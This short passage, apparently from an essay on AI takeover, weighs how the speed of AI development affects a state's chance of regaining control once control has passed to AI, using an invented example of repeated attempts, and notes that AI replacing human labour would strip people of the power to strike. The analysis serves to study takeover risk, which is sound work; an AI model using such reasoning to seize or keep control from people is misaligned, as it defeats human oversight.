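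The speed of AI mainly changes the timing, but this can decide whether a state regains control. In the earlier invented example, a state that could make four attempts had a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If AI moved so fast that there was time for only one attempt, the chance would be 20 per cent.

Replacing human labour might hardly affect when control first passed to AI. It would matter more afterwards, because people trying to regain control would have lost the power to strike.
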